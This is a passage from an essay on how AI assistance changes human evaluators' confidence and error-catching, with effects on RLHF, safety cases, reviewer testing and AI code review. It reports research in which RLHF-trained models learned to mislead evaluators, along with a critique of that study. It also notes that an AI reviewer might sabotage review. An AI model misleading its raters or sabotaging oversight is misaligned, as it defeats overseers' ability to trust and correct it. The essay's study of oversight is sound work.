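People reached 78% accuracy with the most informative of the assistants that were right 66% of the time. People whose assistant was right only 55% of the time, slightly less often than they were on their own, also reached 78%. They did significantly better than people whose assistant was right 66% of the time but had a lower ROC area.

However, participants saw the correct answer after every animation, which gave them a hundred chances to learn what the AI's confidence meant. Evaluators rarely have that opportunity. The results also cover only accuracy, although participants rated their confidence before and after the advice.

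Showing people the AI's confidence didn't make them more accurate in an experiment reported in *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma et al., 2024). The 94 participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from a statistical model that was right 75% of the time. Those who saw the model's confidence followed wrong advice less often than those who saw only its predictions, but they also rejected right advice more often. Their confidence in their own predictions was no better calibrated. However, they gave it before seeing the advice on each case, so the experiment didn't measure confidence in their final decisions.

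The model's confidence was well calibrated, so poor calibration doesn't explain the result. The model was right on six of the ten cases where its confidence averaged 60% and on nine of the ten where it averaged 90%. But using just these two confidence levels to separate its right answers from its wrong ones gives an ROC area of only 0.70. Even on the ten less confident cases, a person gained by overriding the model only if she was right more than 60% of the time. In the dots experiment, too, people were only 2 points more accurate with an ROC area of 0.76 than with one of 0.50.

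Language models often give worse scores than that statistical model. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models are mostly overconfident when asked to state their confidence, and how well that confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones depends on the task and the subject. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found one reason for the overconfidence: six open-weight models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it reduced the overconfidence without retraining. An evaluator who asks a chatbot how sure it is of its own answer is therefore likely to get an inflated figure.

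### Marking the doubtful parts

A single score for a whole answer doesn't show where the mistake might be. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) tested highlighting on individual numbers. Participants had to choose which of two cars had more cargo space relative to its length.

In a first experiment, 90 people compared cars using either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on GPT-3.5. On routine comparisons, both groups were right more than 90% of the time, and the group with the AI tool took about half as long. On the last comparison, the AI tool tended to give one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Only 47% of its users chose the right car, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search, yet the two groups rated their search results as equally reliable.

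In the second experiment, all 120 participants used an AI tool, this time built on GPT-3. For some, the tool highlighted a number in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. For others, it also highlighted the more probable numbers in green. On the difficult comparison, accuracy was 26% without highlighting, 53% with red alone and 58% with both colours.

The improvement came from extra checking, mostly of wrong answers. Among people who asked for the whole comparison in their first query, 15 of 31 with highlighting asked a useful follow-up question when the answer was wrong, compared with 2 of 19 without highlighting. On the previous comparison, where the answer was right, the figures were 5 of 24 with highlighting and 2 of 19 without. Highlighting led to some unnecessary queries, but far fewer than checking everything would have.

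Two features of the study's design helped highlighting succeed. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the difficult comparison, so one follow-up was enough to get the right figures. In ordinary use, the model might repeat its mistake, as Bowman's did about leadership styles. The researchers also chose a case in which the model was likely to give its wrong number a low probability. If a mistake had a high probability, one version would have left it unhighlighted and the other would have highlighted it in a reassuring green.

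Spatharioti and colleagues didn't ask people how sure they were of their choices. People with highlighting rated the tool's results about as reliable (averages of 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5) as people without it did (4.1). Those with highlighting seem to have checked particular numbers more carefully without losing much trust in the tool.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that a disagreement gives them a reason to think again. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this with pictures of meals. People had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for three quarters of the meals.

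Some of the 199 participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The researchers call these last three designs *cognitive forcing*. Their main results combine the three, which did not differ significantly from one another.

| | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
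|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using it still did much worse than people without AI. Accuracy across all meals barely changed, which implies that people did slightly worse when the AI was right. Based on the published averages, their accuracy on those meals seems to have fallen from about 72% to 67%, but the averages are too imprecise to be sure of a difference that small.

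If those figures are right, the benefit depends on how often the AI is right. Writing that share as $p$, the two approaches give equal accuracy when

$$72p + 8(1-p) = 67p + 27(1-p)$$

which gives $p \approx 0.79$. With a more accurate AI, cognitive forcing would lower overall accuracy even though people caught more of its mistakes. People also found the forcing designs more complex. Those who trusted the AI more, or liked a design more, tended to do worse on the meals the AI got wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to which design to choose.

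In another version of the experiment, people saw the AI's explanation along with a confidence score whenever the AI was unsure. They did not perform significantly differently from people who saw the explanation alone.

Buçinca and colleagues didn't measure how confident people were in their own answers. In the yes/no experiment, everyone answered before seeing the model's answer, and the overconfidence gap still grew. Answering first isn't enough to prevent the problem, though the gap might have grown more if people had seen the model's answer from the start.

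### Training people to judge themselves

Ma and colleagues also tried to help people judge their own predictions better. In their second experiment, 241 people predicted incomes without AI. One group had to explain why each prediction might be wrong before rating their confidence. Another could bet coins on each prediction. A third first practised on 20 cases, learning the right answer each time and then seeing a chart of their confidence against their accuracy. A control group did none of these.

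People who considered why they might be wrong, practised with feedback, or placed bets all made more accurate predictions than the control group. The first two methods also improved calibration, but betting did not. Part of the improvement in calibration may simply reflect more accurate predictions, and none of the methods significantly reduced the share of predictions that were confident and wrong. Explaining why a prediction might be wrong took more mental effort, and feedback required extra time and cases with known answers.

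The control group had the worst calibration but rated its confidence as more appropriate than the groups that had considered the opposite or received feedback rated theirs. People who need such training may therefore be unlikely to ask for it.

The next experiment tested whether the feedback training helped people work with AI. Of the 117 participants, 57 received the training, and everyone then saw the AI's predictions and confidence. Trained people were more accurate before and after the advice. They rejected correct advice less often than untrained people did, but followed wrong advice about as often.

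When they disagreed with the AI, trained people more often chose whichever prediction had the higher confidence, their own or the AI's. This reduced errors when the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong. When the AI was unsure and right or confident and wrong, trained people made significantly more errors than untrained people. Confident mistakes matter most for oversight, but we can learn little about them from this result if the experiment used the same mix of cases as the first one. Six of every seven cases where training increased errors would then be right predictions with low confidence.

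People who already judge their own accuracy well seem to get more from AI help. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 people for the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. About two thirds of the participants saw an AI's estimate for half the photographs. Seeing the estimate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from a baseline of about 65.5%.

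The researchers measured calibration as how close a person's average confidence came to their accuracy when they judged photographs without AI help. Among people of equal ability, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 1.4 points more from the AI, or about 20% of the average benefit. People who were poor at the task but knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points.

Most participants were overconfident in their own judgement, by an average of 10.6 points without AI. The more confident people underperformed mainly when the AI was right, presumably because they overrode it, and the less confident underperformed mainly when it was wrong. So 68% of participants with AI did worse than if they had copied its estimates. Overconfidence here led people to ignore good advice, whereas in the puzzle and film experiments people were confident because they had accepted bad advice.

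Caplin and colleagues measured calibration but didn't try to improve it, so something else about well-calibrated people could explain their larger gains. Adjusting for scores on a short intelligence test barely changed the result. It is still unknown whether training people to be better calibrated would produce the same benefit.

Feedback can also cover how people use AI, rather than how often they are right. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 704 people, most of whom practised fractions with a chatbot that gave complete answers only on request. Between problems, some received messages about how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. The messages roughly halved the odds that people would ask for a complete answer, and raised their odds of getting later questions right without AI by about 50%. Awarding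 points for using less help had no detectable effect on either. These were the two preregistered outcomes, and neither shows whether people became better at judging their own answers.

AI help can improve calibration if it makes people test their knowledge. For a master's thesis, *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, Klopukh (2026) had people study passages about the natural and social sciences. They either reread the passages, read a study guide written by ChatGPT, or filled in the blanks in such a guide. Filling in the blanks didn't raise overall test scores, but it reduced overconfidence and made people better at telling which material they had understood. The ordinary study guide did neither. The likely reason is that people notice what they don't know when they can't fill in a blank, which they can miss when reading a finished summary.

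### Lowering confidence or improving discrimination

An intervention can narrow the gap without helping evaluators find mistakes. A warning that "AI is often wrong", for example, might make an evaluator less sure of all her verdicts, including the correct ones. It would help her decide what to recheck only if it lowered her confidence mainly in the wrong ones.

Suppose an evaluator gives 100 verdicts, gets 80 right, and has time to recheck 30. She starts out 95% sure of each one. A general warning could lower her confidence in every verdict to 80%. Better information about particular outputs could instead help her choose which 30 to recheck, so that those include 15 of the 20 errors and the other 70 contain only 5. The table shows each change separately and then both together.

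| | Her confidence | Overconfidence gap | ROC area | Brier score | Errors found in 30 rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 95% on all | 15 points | 0.50 | 0.183 | about 6 of 20 |
| Lower confidence | 80% on all | 0 points | 0.50 | 0.160 | about 6 of 20 |
| Better discrimination | 98% on 70, 88% on 30 | 15 points | 0.78 | 0.167 | 15 of 20 |
| Both | 93% on 70, 50% on 30 | 0 points | 0.78 | 0.121 | 15 of 20 |

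Lowering her confidence makes her perfectly calibrated, but she still has to choose her 30 rechecks at random. Better discrimination between her right and wrong verdicts leaves the gap at 15 points but lets her find more than twice as many errors. The Brier score would rank these two changes in the wrong order for her purpose, because here it improves more from removing the overconfidence than from separating the verdicts.

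Feedback may correct people's average confidence more than it improves their discrimination. Caplin and colleagues cite Haddara and Rahnev's 2022 study of feedback on perceptual decisions, whose subtitle gives the result as "Reduction in bias but no change in sensitivity", where sensitivity means discrimination. Confidence labels and highlighting are meant to improve discrimination by giving people a reason to doubt one answer more than another.

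The distinction between calibration and discrimination also applies to an AI's own confidence scores. According to *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), poor calibration leads users to misread a score, and users learn nothing from a score that doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) warns that lowering a model's confidence enough to suppress its confident mistakes can also remove justified confidence in its right answers.

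Lower confidence can still help an evaluator who has time to spare. If she rechecks every verdict she is less than 90% confident in, the general warning would make her recheck all 100 and find all 20 errors, assuming a recheck always reveals a mistake. With better discrimination, she would recheck 30 and find 15 errors. Finding the other five would take another 70 rechecks.

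## What inflated confidence does to the oversight of stronger models

An evaluator's confidence matters most when other people act on it. If she doubts an output, she can send it to an expert, but if she confidently approves it, a company may use her approval to train the next model or to argue that a model is safe to release. When AI help makes her overconfident, her mistakes can therefore do harm by influencing how models are trained and which ones are released.

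### Errors that never reach the expert

In an invented example, an evaluator reviews a batch of outputs, 100 of which are wrong. She can approve or reject each output or, when in doubt, send it to an expert who always spots any error.

| What happens to the 100 wrong outputs | Without help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator rejects them | 40 | 55 |
| She doubts them and the expert catches them | 40 | 10 |
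| She approves them | 20 | 35 |

With help, the evaluator catches 15 more errors herself, which raises her catch rate from 40% to 55%. But the expert now sees 30 fewer errors, so 35 get through instead of 20. In a study that counted only the evaluator's own rejections, the assistant would appear to have improved oversight.

The result depends on how good the expert is. If the expert catches a share $q$ of the errors he receives and approves the rest, the two arrangements catch equally many when

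$$40 + 40q = 55 + 10q$$

which gives $q = 0.5$. With an expert who catches less than half, the assistant reduces the number of errors that get through. This might seem to favour AI help for overseeing models whose work no expert can check reliably. But an organisation can also refuse to use any output that its evaluators doubt. It then avoids every doubted error, just as if it had a perfect expert, and the lost doubts cost as much as they do in the table.

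Nor does the expert's saved time easily make up for those doubts. Suppose the batch also contains 900 right outputs, of which the evaluator doubts 160 without help and 40 with it, approving the rest. The expert's caseload falls from 200 outputs to 50. If he spends the 150 saved checks on randomly chosen approvals, he will find about

$$150 \times \frac{35}{895} \approx 6$$

errors, leaving 29 to get through. One in five of the outputs she doubted was wrong, compared with about one in 26 of those she approved with help, so random checks are a poor substitute for her doubts.

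None of the experiments described earlier gave people an expert to consult. The film questions came closest because people could answer "I don't know", and those answers nearly disappeared when AI was available. An assistant can also create useful doubts, as the red highlighting did in the car comparisons. In that case, the table would look quite different.

### Approval as training data

Developers commonly train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict the ratings. The developers then train the first model to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings.

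This can go wrong if raters approve many wrong outputs. Suppose a share $a$ of outputs is right, and people approve a share $t$ of the right ones and a share $w$ of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is

$$A = a\,t + (1-a)\,w$$

If half of a model's outputs are right, and people approve 70% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, they approve 55% of outputs overall. Training could raise approval to 65% by making 83% of the outputs right, or by leading people to approve 60% of the wrong ones without making any more outputs right. A developer who looks only at the approval rate can't tell which happened.

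In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real evaluators. The evaluators judged outputs that small language models produced before and after training, without knowing which version they were judging. In the reading task, 35 people each had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers about a long story was correct, after seeing the model's answer and its argument. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run their own tests.

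The researchers ran the reading task with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users.

| Task | Wrong outputs approved, before → after training | Evaluators' error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
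| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while the models' accuracy hardly improved. In the first reading experiment, the evaluators were wrong more often than chance. They used the full three minutes on both versions in the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier.

Evaluators rated their confidence that each output was correct at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. After the model was trained, they gave 100% to more of the wrong answers in the reading task and 75% to more of the wrong programs. Wen and colleagues warn against treating these ratings as true probabilities. In the programming task, they paid $9 for a right verdict given with certainty and $1 for a wrong one, compared with $4 and $2 for verdicts given with 75% confidence. If an evaluator's chance of being right is $p$, certainty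 pays $1 + 8p$ dollars on average and 75% confidence pays $2 + 2p$. Certainty therefore pays more whenever $p$ is above one sixth, even for someone guessing between two options. The payments were the same for both versions of the model, so the change in confidence is more informative than its level.

In their 2026 critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs in the training set-up may explain much of this result. In the reading task, the training program cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, nearly nine in ten lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance of finding the right answer, and the reward model, which was never given the story, could not reward it for doing so. The problem was milder in the programming task, where about a third of the task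 descriptions were cut short.

They then corrected the reading experiment that used the general reward model by supplying the full stories, switching to a newer language model that could read them, and having it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from about 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, and the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. That pattern may therefore depend on the model or instructions as well as on the missing text.

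The critique is limited because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human evaluators and corrected only one of the three experiments. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that these experiments show how strong the effect is in ordinary training. In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers say they deliberately limited the reward model's information to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They also say cutting off long texts is common in popular training software.

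The dispute doesn't undermine the finding that people approved more wrong answers from these particular trained models. It is much less clear that ordinary RLHF produces such models, and the increases of 24 and 18 points shouldn't be used as estimates for commercial systems. Both teams also found that training worked better when the reward depended on whether answers were right. In a further test, Wen's team rewarded the model directly for correct answers, and it misled evaluators far less often. Helping raters check facts should therefore improve training, but help that only makes them more willing to approve answers could make it worse.

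### What a sign-off is worth

Companies also rely on people's judgement when they argue that a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Such an argument might include a reviewer's statement that she examined the system's work and found no serious flaw.

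She may be completely sincere, but how much her statement is worth depends on how often she catches flaws. Suppose one in five pieces of work has a serious flaw, and she approves 95% of the sound ones. If her error-catch rate is $E$, the chance that a piece of work she has approved is flawed is

$$\frac{0.2\,(1-E)}{0.2\,(1-E) + 0.8 \times 0.95}$$

| Error-catch rate | Chance that approved work is flawed |
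|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 11.6% |
| 5% | 20.0% |

In the last row, the evaluator rejects flawed and sound work equally often, so her approval is no evidence that the work is sound. She might feel 95% sure in all three cases. Her confidence would add information only if it tended to be lower for the flawed work she approved than for the sound work.

Expert opinion caused a related problem in a real risk assessment. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued, partly from a survey about how its model Claude Opus 4.6 was being used, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research and development. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions,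 and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The conclusion was probably right, but the survey couldn't establish it.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can estimate a reviewer's error-catch rate by slipping known errors into the work she normally reviews and counting how many she rejects. She should have her usual assistant and amount of time. The test should also include sound work, to measure how often she rejects it, and record her confidence and which cases she escalates. In the earlier example, the test would show that the assistant had raised her own catch rate but reduced the number of errors that reached the expert.

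A handful of planted errors gives only a rough answer. If she catches 18 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Even if she catches all 20, she might still miss up to 14% of such errors in the long run. To show with 95% confidence that her rate is at least 95%, she would have to catch 59 in a row, because

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

To show a rate of at least 99%, she would have to catch 299 in a row.

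Waiting for the model to make 59 mistakes would take much longer than planting them. If one output in 100 is wrong, a reviewer must check about 5,900 outputs to see that many, and someone else must find out which outputs were wrong. Planted errors are therefore most useful when the evaluated model is usually right.

However, planted flaws may be easier to spot than the model's own errors. Suppose the reviewer in the sign-off example catches 90% of the planted flaws but only 40% of the real ones. Her employer will believe that 2.6% of the work she approves is flawed, when the true figure is about 13.6%. McAleese and colleagues made their planted bugs harder to find by using only those that an existing critic sometimes missed. But a person still had to invent and describe every bug, so the method can't produce errors that nobody understands. A reviewer who knows about the test may also look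 harder than usual, especially if the planted flaws make errors more common than in her normal work.

The results can also go out of date. Jain and colleagues found that assistance that had helped novice fact-checkers stopped making a measurable difference once they had more practice. An organisation would need to repeat the test whenever its reviewers, its assistant or the evaluated model changed significantly.

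### AI reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic

Real past errors avoid some of the problems with planted ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used such errors to test the AI systems that review their code, but neither has reported running the same test on the people who work with those systems.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes an AI reviewer that reads every change proposed to OpenAI's own code. The researchers tested it on problems that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. It found more of the known problems in code written by people than in code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding system. Its performance also fell faster on Codex's code when the researchers limited its computation. The test left out bugs that the earlier reviewer had missed, so the new one probably catches a smaller share of all bugs than its score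 suggests.

OpenAI also reports that programmers changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is about equally effective on both. But these figures don't count the bugs it didn't comment on. The same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, so it may miss the same bugs when reviewing that it missed when writing.

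The company deliberately chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers tend to bypass a noisy tool. Its rule weighs the cost $S$ that a correct comment would save against the cost $V$ of checking the comment and the harm $F$ of a false alarm. If the comment has a probability $p$ of being correct, it is worth making when

$$p\,S - V - (1-p)\,F > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

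Suppose checking a comment takes an hour and a false alarm does another hour's worth of harm. A possible bug that would waste ten hours if missed is worth reporting if it is more than about 18% likely to be real. For a bug that would waste three hours, the likelihood must be above 50%. A clean review can therefore mean that the system found possible bugs that were too unlikely or too minor to report. An engineer who takes it to mean the code has no bugs will be overconfident even if the system works as intended.

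Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk", because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz says people at OpenAI have already begun to rely on the reviewer to verify code. The company monitors how many problems get through, and she says this isn't yet a prominent problem. The written account reports that fewer approved changes have later needed bug fixes. This is encouraging, though other improvements during the same period could have contributed.

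Anthropic uses an AI reviewer too. *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, reports a retrospective analysis of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot website. The reviewer would have caught about a third of them and missed the rest. This is a demanding test, because these bugs had reached users despite the checks in place at the time. The published result doesn't include a false-alarm rate.

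The analysis couldn't show how the AI reviewer would have affected the engineers' own checking. Suppose engineers miss 30 bugs in a year and the AI reviewer catches a third of them, leaving 20. If the engineers check less carefully because they know the AI is there, and miss 45 bugs instead, the same catch rate leaves 30, as many as without the AI. This may be too pessimistic, since the extra bugs might be easy ones that the AI is more likely to catch. An experiment could settle this by planting errors and comparing engineers who have the AI reviewer with engineers who don't.

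### From lay participants to expert overseers

Most of the experiments on confidence used people recruited online, who spent a few minutes on unfamiliar questions with a model that is now out of date. Overseers at an AI company would know more and have more at stake, so the measured gaps between confidence and accuracy may not apply to them.

Expertise should help because an expert can check more of the answer herself. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, online recruits became more accurate at working unaided as they gained practice. But experience doesn't guarantee good calibration. The professional developers who used Copilot seldom recognised that their code was insecure, whether they wrote it with AI or without. Trębacz says that even very experienced engineers find it hard to tell whether a review comment is correct when the code isn't theirs. More than once, she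 has dismissed a comment on her own old code, then found after an hour's work that the AI was right. She was too confident in her own judgement, which can be just as dangerous when the assistant has found a real error.

AI researchers also seem to misjudge how much AI helps them. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the typical respondent estimated that a new model let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate such gains. These estimates concern productivity, so they don't show that the same people would be overconfident when judging whether an output is correct.

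More time could let overseers check evidence that participants in short experiments had to take on trust. Wen's evaluators had three minutes for a story that takes much longer to read. But more time may not be enough, since Recchia's freelancers became surer of wrong answers after 20 minutes of research. Real overseers may also be short of time. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human review had become a bottleneck. If engineers spent the same number of hours on review as before, each line would get an eighth of the review time.

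A team can catch errors that one person misses. If two reviewers each miss 35% of errors and their mistakes are independent, only about 12% of errors will get past both. But if they use the same assistant and it misleads them on the same outputs, 35% could get past both. A team that wants the benefit of a second opinion should therefore have at least one member form a view without the assistant, or with a different one.

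Overseers could learn from feedback when to trust the assistant, as people judging coloured dots seem to have done. Software gives some feedback because a serious bug may eventually cause a failure, but a reviewer who approves an argument about how a future model will behave may never learn whether she was right. Even where feedback exists, it becomes rarer as models improve. Someone who reviews 100 outputs with an error rate of 1% will encounter about one error, and she can learn almost nothing from it about her ability to catch them.

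Better assistants may shrink the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A user who is 85% sure of a chatbot's answers is overconfident if 70% are right, but not if 90% are. This is a good reason not to apply the gaps from the film questions, or from experiments with GPT-3.5, to current models. But the errors that remain may be subtler. An evaluator who defers to a model that is almost always right will be highly accurate and can be well calibrated, even though they catch none of its errors. The danger for oversight could therefore grow while the average gap shrinks.

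The size of the effect seems unlikely to carry over from lay participants to expert overseers. But a convincing assistant could still make experts doubt incorrect claims less, because that possibility doesn't depend on careless participants or a weak model. An organisation has to measure whether this happens among its own overseers.

### Why AI help is still worth having

People reviewing without an assistant also miss errors and are often overconfident. CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than experienced contractors, and Anthropic's reviewer would have stopped bugs that everyone else missed. As AI systems produce more work, the alternative to assisted review may be a quick glance or no human review.

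Jain and colleagues give several reasons to keep people involved in reviewing rather than leave it to AI systems, though they cite a 2024 review which found that human-AI teams often perform worse than the better of the two would alone. Human values change, and people may have to tell an AI system what they want in situations it hasn't encountered. An AI reviewer might also sabotage the review, and a person could help detect this. And because people and AI have different weaknesses, it may be harder for a model to exploit both at once. Each of these reasons supports human review only if people can still disagree with the assistant when it is wrong, even after getting its help.

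The escalation example suggests one way to add help without losing the evaluator's doubts. She could first judge each output alone and send every doubtful case to the expert, regardless of the assistant's assessment. She would then use the assistant only on outputs she was about to approve. The expert would still receive the 40 doubted errors, the evaluator would still reject the same 40 herself, and the assistant could only reduce the remaining 20. This would take more work, because the expert's caseload would stay at 200 outputs and the evaluator would review many outputs twice. It would also work only if she took the first look seriously. Some participants in the yes/no experiment by Sun and colleagues may have rushed their first answers because they expected help.
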